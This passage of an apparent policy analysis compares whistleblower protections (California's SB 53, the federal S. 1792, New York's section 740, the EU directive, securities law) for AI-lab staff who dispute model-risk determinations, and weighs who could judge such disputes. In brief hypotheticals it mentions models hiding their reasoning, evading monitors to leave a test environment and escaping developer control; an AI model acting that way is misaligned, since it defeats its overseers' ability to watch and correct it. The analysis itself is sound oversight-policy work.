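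The warning would also have to be about a subject the law covers. A model that hides its reasoning might escape its developer's control, which is one of the incidents that SB 53 covers. But if an employee warned only of an industry trend towards models whose reasoning can't be read, a court might not find a specific danger in it. Her claim would be much stronger if she had warned that a particular model's monitors were missing its attempts to leave a test environment, and that the company was about to connect it to the internet.

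A report that OpenAI had broken the law would also be protected, for instance a report that a new design made it impossible to do the monitoring the company might have promised in its public framework. Promises outside the framework are less useful to an employee. Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and two days before the dismissals the company signed a White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but a complaint that OpenAI was ignoring it would not by itself be a report of an SB 53 violation.

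The researchers' letter does not describe any report of a specific danger or violation. They may have made one without mentioning it, since they wrote the letter to defend the company's open culture and had no need to set out a legal claim. Nobody outside the company can say whether SB 53 protected them without knowing what they told their superiors.

The House Democrats' letter mentions a clearer example. Constantin reports that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The warning went to people with authority and identified a specific failing. If the company had punished either employee for it, the main legal question left would have been whether the employee reasonably feared a large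 enough disaster or a breach of the law.

### How a confidentiality rule enters the proof

A company can use a breach of its confidentiality rule as its independent reason for a dismissal. If the biologist sends her test results to the Attorney General and also to a friend at another AI company, only the first disclosure is protected. The company may dismiss her for the second if it can show that it would have dismissed anyone who did the same.

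A developer can't use its confidentiality rule against the protected report itself. SB 53 forbids a developer to enforce any policy that prevents such a report, so a developer that said it had punished an employee for telling the Attorney General its secrets would be admitting retaliation. Section 1102.5 protects employees less, because it has an exception for action against those who violate trade-secret confidentiality. Section 1107.1, the SB 53 provision, has no such exception, so a covered employee whose evidence includes details of a model's design has a good reason to rely on SB 53 if she can.

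The clarity of the rule matters a great deal at the second stage. If OpenAI had a written policy that plainly banned sharing model designs with Greenblatt, and investigators found them in the chats, it would have strong evidence that it would have acted regardless of anyone's opinions about safety. If managers had allowed similar conversations for months, the company would find it much harder to show that an ordinary employee would have lost his job for them. Korbak and colleagues say that conduct considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The written rules and the company's treatment of other people who broke them would help settle this.

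Calling Greenblatt "an outsider" oversimplifies his position. In a letter sent before the dismissals, Casar (2026) noted that OpenAI had answered his questions about the summer's incidents partly by citing independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer. Since the company was publicly relying on Redwood's work, some contact between them is unsurprising. But that does not show that anyone had permission to discuss the design of Astra, a different subject, or to use private chats for it.

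The deleted messages could hurt either side, because neither the researchers nor OpenAI can produce them to show whether the conversations were harmless. Their absence would probably hurt OpenAI more at the second stage, where it carries the heavier burden of proof. But the company may have other evidence, and using disappearing messages may have broken a rule about keeping records. Disappearing messages are also a common privacy setting, so using them does not show that the researchers had anything to hide.

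A court would have to consider each researcher separately. Proof that one of them had shared a design would not be evidence about Wang's email. If her account is right, OpenAI would need to explain why it would have dismissed any employee who clicked on one message using access they had asked to have removed. If it has evidence that she did more, her case would look much weaker.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

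OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling future superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

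He has also said that he had earlier sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure. If his account is true, it shows why the test has a second stage. The company might have had a genuine complaint about the document, but that complaint alone would have earned him only a warning. However, SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and even today it would protect the memo only if the memo described a large enough danger or a violation.

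In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Her case shows that a suspicious sequence of events may do little to support a legal claim. Erotica is not a catastrophic risk, so even if OpenAI had dismissed her for opposing it, the protection for reporting such risks would not have covered her. She would have needed to report that the plan, or something else the company was doing, was illegal.

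It is tempting to see a pattern in these cases, since each time the company lost someone who had criticised it and denied that the criticism was the reason. But the Aschenbrenner case could also help OpenAI, because it suggests that the company has dismissed people for sharing documents with outside researchers since at least 2024. A better test would be what happened to employees who shared similar material but had never criticised anything. If 40 people had done so and only the 3 critics lost their jobs, the pattern would be hard to explain innocently. (These figures are illustrative.)

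### Why mixed motives are hard to disprove

A dismissal often has several causes, and the people who decide on it may not know which one mattered most. Suppose an executive has argued for months with an employee about a model's safety, then learns that she sent a document to an evaluator without approval. He is angrier than he would have been with someone he liked, and he dismisses her. He may sincerely believe that he is enforcing the rule requiring approval. A court has to infer whether he would have dismissed a friendlier colleague for the same breach, even though he never faced that decision.

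Retaliation is especially difficult to prove when the company's stated reason is "loss of trust". OpenAI said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust", which is reasonable for a company whose staff handle valuable secrets. But managers may stop trusting an employee because she leaks, or because she keeps telling them that they are wrong. A company that gives this reason should be able to say what she did to lose its trust. If it can't, a jury may suspect that her dissent was part of the reason.

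Safety staff are also unusually exposed to this mixture of real violations and bad motives. They deal with secrets and outsiders every week, so a determined investigator could probably find some breach by almost any of them. A company that searches only the phones of people who have complained may find real violations and still have had a bad reason for searching. In the October case, the reported trigger was a news article about Astra's design, which would give any company cause to investigate, but it would still help to know why the search led to these three.

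Companies face this difficulty too. An employee who has criticised a model can claim that any later setback was retaliation, and her employer will have trouble proving otherwise. An employer may even keep a careless employee because dismissing her looks risky. California has put most of this uncertainty on the employer. That seems right, because the employer wrote the rules, made the decision and holds most of the records. It can also protect itself with little effort by recording its reasons at the time and punishing the same breach in the same way for everyone.

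### Fear among colleagues and the need for secrecy

The main complaint in the researchers' letter is that the dismissals have made the colleagues who remain afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Wang went further on X and warned that others could be dismissed next without learning why.

There is little evidence so far that the dismissals have made other employees afraid to object, and it comes mostly from three people who have just lost their jobs and from sympathetic commentators. Fear is also hard to measure from outside, because an observer may not be able to tell whether employees are afraid to object or have no objections. Still, the effect is plausible. An employee who sees a colleague escorted out after working with an evaluator, and can't find out what he did wrong, has an obvious reason to say less to evaluators herself. Even if she doesn't believe the company retaliated,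 she can't be sure what she is allowed to do.

This could directly damage determinations, because an evaluator often depends on staff to explain which tests are misleading or which log is missing. If staff answer only the exact question asked and refer everything else to the legal department, the evaluator may miss the problem it was invited to find.

OpenAI's need for secrecy is just as real. The Free Press Journal reports that only weeks earlier, police had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Details of a new model's design could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government. A leak can also harm safety if a design that makes models more capable but harder to monitor spreads to companies that would use it with fewer precautions. Evaluators also have reason to be discreet, because companies will show them less if information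 seems likely to leak through them.

Much of this conflict comes from vague rules. A company could give staff a written list of what they may tell each evaluator, a named person who can approve anything else the same day, and a company-run chat that keeps its messages. It could also tell a dismissed employee in writing which rule she broke, and give colleagues a version of that explanation without the secrets. Employees would then have less to fear from an honest conversation with METR. The company would have better evidence against someone who had leaked, and could more easily prove that it had not dismissed her for her opinions.

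## Federal, New York and European protections compared

SB 53 did not protect what OpenAI's researchers told METR, and it does not protect contractors. Other laws protect more people or more kinds of reports, and Congress has considered a national law.

| Law or bill | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Belief required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 and the near-identical defense bill amendment (not law) | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, security lapses | Managers, regulators, police, Congress | Reasonable belief | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
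| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees of AI companies | Violations of federal AI law | Managers and government | Reasonable belief | Remedies for retaliation |
| Federal securities law | Employees of public companies and some of their contractors' staff; anyone who reports to the SEC | Fraud on investors, breaches of SEC rules | SEC; for public companies, also managers and Congress | Reasonable belief | Job back, back pay (double for reports to the SEC) |
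| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Managers; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Reasonable belief | Job back or future pay, lost wages, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors and their staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employer, authorities; the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Compensation under national law |

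None of these protects an employee merely for disputing a determination, though some come closer than SB 53 does.

### Where the federal bills stand

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Senator Chuck Grassley. It would cover any employer whose staff or contractors work with AI, so it would protect people at start-ups too small for SB 53 to cover.

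Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. The Senate sent it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions that day, and Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a legislative tracker, lists no later action. The bill has been delayed despite having support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to endorse it.

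In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to attach nearly the same text to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The Congressional Record (2026) shows their amendment "ordered to lie on the table" on June 24, so the Senate could still take it up later. But senators submitted more than 200 amendments that day, and most such amendments never get a vote. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

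Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether the bill keeps the draft's whistleblower section. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and referral to two committees.

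None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The defense bill is therefore the last realistic chance this year, though sponsors can reintroduce their proposals in the new Congress.

### A danger with no minimum number of victims

S. 1792 uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which comes from the law that protects federal employees. The danger may be to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, or of its list of incidents.

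*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a case that illustrates the difference. A company's tests show that people can trick its new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think attackers could easily get round, publicly misreports the tests and releases the model.

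SB 53's danger ground might not protect an employee who reported this. Damage in the tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, and if people direct the attacks, the incident may not be a kind the law covers. She could still report the misleading statements as a violation. Under S. 1792 she could report the danger itself, because attacks on infrastructure are a recognizable threat to the public whatever they cost.

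The word "specific" still matters, however. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) emphasises that courts interpreting the phrase for federal employees did not require a catastrophe. But Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of "highly speculative future harms" will probably remain unprotected. An employee who thinks Anthropic has doubled the pace of AI research, when the company puts the speed-up just below a factor of 2, would have the same trouble as under SB 53, because she would have to explain what specific harm the faster research was about to cause.

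S. 1792 also protects reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system. These reports don't require an estimate of harm, so a security engineer could report an unlocked server without predicting what a thief would do with the model on it. For someone who disputes a capability determination, this protection is useful mainly when the determination led the company to choose weaker security.

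### The determination as a defence

S. 1792 would protect an employee who reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not one who reports only the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and another nonprofit, call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle the meaning. Until then, a company could cite almost anything it had done as a response.

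The wording is particularly bad for someone who disputes whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company can present its determination as its response. Suppose the biologist warns a senator that a model can help people make a weapon. The company answers that it tested the model for six weeks, consulted outside specialists and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It would call this an appropriate response, and she would have to argue that the conclusion was so poor, or the safeguards so weak, that the response was inadequate.

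The timing of her report could also leave her unprotected. If she discovers on Monday that the filters don't work and tells her manager that afternoon, the company has not yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect that first warning, even though companies should want such reports.

The bill's text partly answers these objections. It protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, and the definition of a violation includes the failure to respond. She therefore needs a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. This makes the double burden lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't solve the problem of the first warning. Their proposed remedy, deleting the phrase, is simple and would leave a standard courts already know how to apply.

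### What critics still want, and the answers

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass S. 1792, preferably with changes. One gap is in its coverage of outside evaluators. A METR researcher who tests a developer's model works for METR, so the bill would not protect her if the developer punished METR for what she reported. Yet she might be the first to see that the developer had published only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

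The history of financial whistleblowing suggests that such gaps matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff who report fraud at public companies, but the Labor Department at first read it narrowly. By the count Gitau and colleagues cite, the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

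S. 1792 provides double back pay, but it does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether unvested shares count as back pay. According to self-reported figures, the median total pay of an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If half of a fired engineer's pay was equity and a court counts only the cash, she would receive about $557,000 for a year of lost work, which only replaces that year's full pay. She could also lose several years of unvested shares. The bill allows compensatory damages, which might include the shares, but she could not be sure of recovering them.

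The critics also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $500 million, compared with the $10,000 California can fine a company for retaliation. They want Congress to create a presumption of retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already has in some cases. Staff on work visas need other protections, since losing a job can also mean having to leave the country.

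Supporters of the bill as written stress that it requires little of companies. Bullock and Arnold point out that a company can comply just by not punishing people who lawfully report wrongdoing, without delaying a product or adopting any particular safety practice. They also noted in mid-2025 that the bill had met no substantial opposition from industry. The large fines and criminal penalties that Gitau and colleagues also propose could provoke such opposition.

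The sharpest disagreement is over warnings to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Bullock and Arnold think it sensible to protect only reports to managers and government, because a broader law might let an angry employee give valuable secrets to competitors. They are right about the risk, but a rule for imminent danger could protect a warning without protecting the publication of a model's design. The narrower protection does less harm when the dispute is over whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since journalists are rarely better placed than officials to judge a virology test.

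### Whether federal law would displace state law

S. 1792 has no clause that displaces state law, so an employee in California or New York could use whichever law suited her better. But the only legal violations the bill covers are violations of federal law. If a California employee's company broke its safety framework, she would rely on state law to report the breach and on the bill to report any danger it caused. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws too, because the states have moved faster than Congress.

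According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be among those most affected. States could still enforce general laws and rules about how people use AI. The restriction is much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI rules that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

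The draft would replace the lost duties with similar federal ones, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. It would protect employees who report violations of federal AI law, so the biologist would still be protected if she reported that her company had skipped a required test. But she might lose SB 53's protection for reporting dangers. A court would have to decide whether a rule against punishing staff at AI developers "specifically regulates" the development of models or is ordinary employment law.

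*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, claims that the draft would make leading state whistleblower laws a national standard. That is true for employees in states with no such protection. But a covered employee in California could be worse off, because the draft's whistleblower section does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. It also lacks SB 53's duties to tell staff their rights and to give them an anonymous internal channel.

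Campaigners anticipated such a trade. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition supported S. 1792 but rejected any deal to pass it in return for giving up the states' power to regulate AI. The coalition argued that whistleblowers would then be reporting conduct that was no longer illegal. This argument is strongest against a bill that abolishes state duties without replacing them, so it is weaker against the draft, which has duties of its own.

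The FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation. The Act's effect would depend largely on whether "new" leaves SB 53 in force.

### Telling the SEC that investors were misled

An employee can already use federal securities law if her company has misled investors about its models. Anonymous OpenAI staff complained to the SEC in 2024 about their contracts, but a report about a capability threshold determination would concern what the company had told investors.

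Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud on investors to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible violations to the SEC itself, and also applies to private companies. Dodd-Frank also offers a reward of 10 to 30% of what the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its programme began.

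The route is more relevant now that Anthropic has described a threshold to investors in its 2026 filing for a share offering. According to Ajeya Cotra of METR, the company wrote in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material errors in such a document, and Sarbanes-Oxley covers its staff once the shares are registered.

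The word "may" could matter because, in a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, the Ninth Circuit held that a warning about what might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. If Anthropic's leaders had privately concluded in October that the company had crossed the threshold (there is no evidence that they had), an employee who knew this could report that "may" was misleading. She would also need to explain why investors would care, for instance because crossing the threshold obliges the company to spend heavily on security.

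An honest disagreement is much harder to report, because a determination is largely an opinion. The US Supreme Court ruled on statements of opinion in *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed it was obeying the law. The Court held that an opinion does not mislead investors just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can if the company doesn't hold it or leaves out facts about the basis for it that investors would expect to hear.

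The court then gave an example close to the biologist's position. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company does not have to mention the doubt, even if the junior lawyer later turns out to be right. A lone dissenter therefore has little to report. The biologist would have more if most of the testing team had disagreed with the determination, or if the company had told investors that it relied on tests it never ran.

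As with SB 53, the biologist needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken, and a court may excuse her mistakes about securities law more readily than mistakes about biology. She would still be wise to see a lawyer first. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint must reach the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, and an employee who tells only her manager has no claim under Dodd-Frank.

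### New York

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and individual contractors. LawAI notes that it can apply even when significant harm affects only one person.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is probably the best American law now in force for an employee who fears what a model can do. Suppose a tester in a company's New York office finds that a model could help a poisoner kill 20 people. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not cover her report because 20 deaths are too few, but section 740 could. Under section 740, she would not have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately, or that her job involved critical safety incidents.

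Section 740 also protects someone who objects to a dangerous activity or refuses to take part in it. If the biologist worked in New York and refused to sign an assessment because she reasonably believed the release would endanger the public, the company could not lawfully dismiss her for refusing. S. 1792 has no such rule, and Gitau and colleagues want to add one to protect people who refuse orders to break the law.

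An employee would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. Someone who has already argued with her manager about a determination has probably done this. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects her manager to destroy evidence. If the company retaliates, she has two years to sue.

New York's law offers limited protection in a purely technical dispute because, as under SB 53, the danger must come from something the employer does, not from the model's ability alone. It does not protect an evaluator's staff from retaliation by the developer. It is also of little use to someone who lives and works in San Francisco, even if her employer has an office in New York.

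The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, does not add a separate whistleblower section. As amended, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These duties help employees indirectly, because section 740 protects reports of any violation of law. Once the act takes effect, a tester in New York will be able to report that her company has broken the safety framework that the RAISE Act requires, much as a tester in California can under SB 53.

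### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, amended the directive to cover breaches of the Act from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, but it did not propose changing the whistleblower date.

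The EU directive covers far more people than any American law. It protects contractors and their staff, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. A METR researcher working in the EU under a contract with a developer would have a reasonable claim to protection.

European protection covers breaches of law but, unlike New York's rule, not dangers as such. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to matters such as public health and safety. SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own framework. A European employee who reasonably believes that her company left a serious risk unmitigated by wrongly declaring a model safe can therefore describe this as a breach of the AI Act.

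The directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating its wording, and she may report a reasonable suspicion of a breach that is very likely but has not yet happened. A company could argue that the AI Act requires only that an assessment be done properly, even if its conclusion is wrong. Courts have not settled this, but the directive requires only that she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true and within the law's scope.

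An employee can report through her company's channel or to the authorities. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool for people who work with the companies that develop them. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and stay anonymous while still receiving questions and updates. This is useful for technical complaints, which officials will rarely understand from the first message.

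The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. An employee may go to a journalist if the authorities have not acted within the time allowed, usually three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public interest. The 2024 "right to warn" letter asked for something close to this. If her employer then dismisses her, she need only show that she made the report and suffered harm. The law then presumes retaliation, and the employer must justify the dismissal.

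However, these rights depend on national law, and most frontier AI research happens outside the EU. An employee in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but she would struggle to get a European court to reinstate her in a job governed by California law. A colleague in Dublin who reported the same test results would be much safer.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses risk more directly. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, companies should leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A dissenting employee can cite this provision if the company assumes a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold because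 nobody has proven that it has.

The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, telling them about the whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about such risks that they reasonably believe is true. This wording covers a risk even if nobody has broken a law, so it fits a disputed determination better than the directive does. But these are examples rather than strict duties, and an employee cannot sue her company for ignoring them.

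## Who can judge the dispute once it is reported

Suppose the biologist reports that a model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold, and the law keeps her company from punishing her. Someone still has to decide whether she is right, which requires access to the test results and enough knowledge of virology to interpret them. If she is right, someone must also have the power to make the company act. Few of the people she could tell have the access, knowledge and power to do all of this.

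### California's agencies

The Attorney General can investigate a company that may have broken the law, but LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene otherwise. So the danger ground encourages the biologist to report a lawful danger to officials who may be unable to act on it. Staff on the state's whistleblower hotline must refer calls to the appropriate government authority, but it isn't obvious which authority that is for a dangerous model.

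If she also alleges a breach of the safety framework, the office can demand documents, as it did from OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, and ask a court for a penalty. It could hire a virologist to help decide whether the company had followed its framework, but the company could have followed it fully and still misread the crop disease exercise.

The Office of Emergency Services is better placed to judge the technical question, because its staff can compare the incident reports and risk summaries that several developers send it. The biologist has no protection if she warns this office of a danger directly, but the Attorney General may pass her report to it. However, LawAI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. If the office's staff agreed with her, they could ask the company to delay the release, but the company could refuse.

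LawAI thinks both agencies need access to specialised expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, explains why this matters so much for SB 53. Under the law, companies manage their own risks because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and the government is relied on to verify their claims. The study concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also warns that early choices, such as how much detail to expect in a safety framework, will affect how the state manages risk for years. An official could check a determination against a detailed framework, but would have little except the company's opinion to go on if the framework were vague.

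The state has started to gain some expertise. One of the study's authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. So the state is competing with companies that can pay far more, and there are few people to hire.

California may soon give its agencies a larger role. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered them to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework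 is getting even stronger* (2026). Under such a system, an independent tester could repeat the disputed exercise and the state could act on the result. The shutdown power would also make expertise more important, since an official would have to decide how far to trust a lone dissenter before shutting down a product that millions of people use.

These are only recommendations. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster route needs a two-thirds vote or some other special measure. Two recent laws on auditing will be of limited help because neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

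### Federal and European bodies

A report to a federal authority is protected too, but LawAI observes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The SEC could examine what the company told investors. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but it has depended on voluntary agreements with developers. Neither is well placed to order a company to reverse a determination.

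Congress could at least obtain the evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should read METR's full report on the company's research. A committee with that report could question the people who judged whether the threshold had been crossed. But hearings are better at publicizing disagreements than settling them, and members would still need experts to explain the answers.

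The European AI Office has the strongest powers of any body the biologist could approach. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from a developer and evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, even without suspecting a breach. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

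Her report could therefore lead someone to test the model again, which is what she most needs. The office can also get outside help, and METR already gives it technical assistance. But these powers are new and designed for models on the European market, so the office may find it harder to act on a model that only a company's own staff use. An evaluation that starts after a complaint might also finish long after the release.

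### Outside evaluators as judges

METR understands the tests better than most officials do, and it now works inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

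These terms seem better than the ones for METR's autumn reviews, which gave Anthropic broad redaction rights and, in one case, a veto. But a company that decides what counts as sensitive can still remove the evidence readers need to check a disputed determination.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, and independence from the company. METR clearly has the expertise, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it lacks the independence. He cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team studying Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and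 had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

These are real conflicts, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, first over the evidence in the February risk report and then over whether the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so its conclusion differed from its initial assumption.

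Gyges is more convincing when he argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion about this. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot stop its examiner from asking about its loans.

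An employee can probably tell METR informally that she disagrees with a determination. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and follow the decisions about how the company builds and releases models. METR has also received internal criticism in writing. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which examines the company's safety arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied on another draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

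However, Anthropic chose to hand over those documents. METR is there to answer its own questions, and an employee who volunteers an objection has no right to a ruling from it. California law also does not protect what she tells METR, and the dismissals at OpenAI show why that might worry her. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. It plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators. That proposal would be a good place to include a written right for staff to take technical objections to them, with protection from retaliation.

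Even an independent evaluator with full access might not be able to settle some disputes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If the evaluator also keeps its evidence secret, the public has to trust one group's judgment instead of another's. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' results are hard to compare when their methods are inconsistent. This objection to an outside ruling is weaker when the dispute is about biological weapons, where experts can at least argue about laboratory results, than when it is about misalignment.

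### Asking an expert without revealing a secret

AIWI's Third Opinion service can help an employee find out whether her objection is sound before she risks reporting it. She sends a question anonymously, leaving out confidential information. AIWI works with her to find suitable independent experts, puts the question to them and passes back their answers.

The biologist could ask three specialists how much a 16-hour planning exercise shows about someone's ability to complete months of laboratory work, without naming the company, the model or the crop disease. If they told her that such exercises are a poor guide, she might drop the complaint or ask for a longer trial. If she went ahead with the complaint anyway, a judge might ask why she had done so against their advice. If they agreed with her, she would have some evidence that her belief was reasonable, which could help her in court.

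Third Opinion's experts can answer only the question an employee asks. They cannot see the results, so they may miss a flaw that would be obvious to a colleague, and they have no power over the determination. A detailed question might also identify the employee, since perhaps only a dozen people know about an unusual exercise. It is unclear how many insiders have used Third Opinion or whether its answers have changed anyone's mind.

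### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has two procedures for technical dissent among its staff. The first applies while a document is a draft. An employee who disagrees with it can formally refuse to concur and write down her reasons. Her supervisor comments, the people responsible for the document reply, and the agency keeps the whole exchange in its records.

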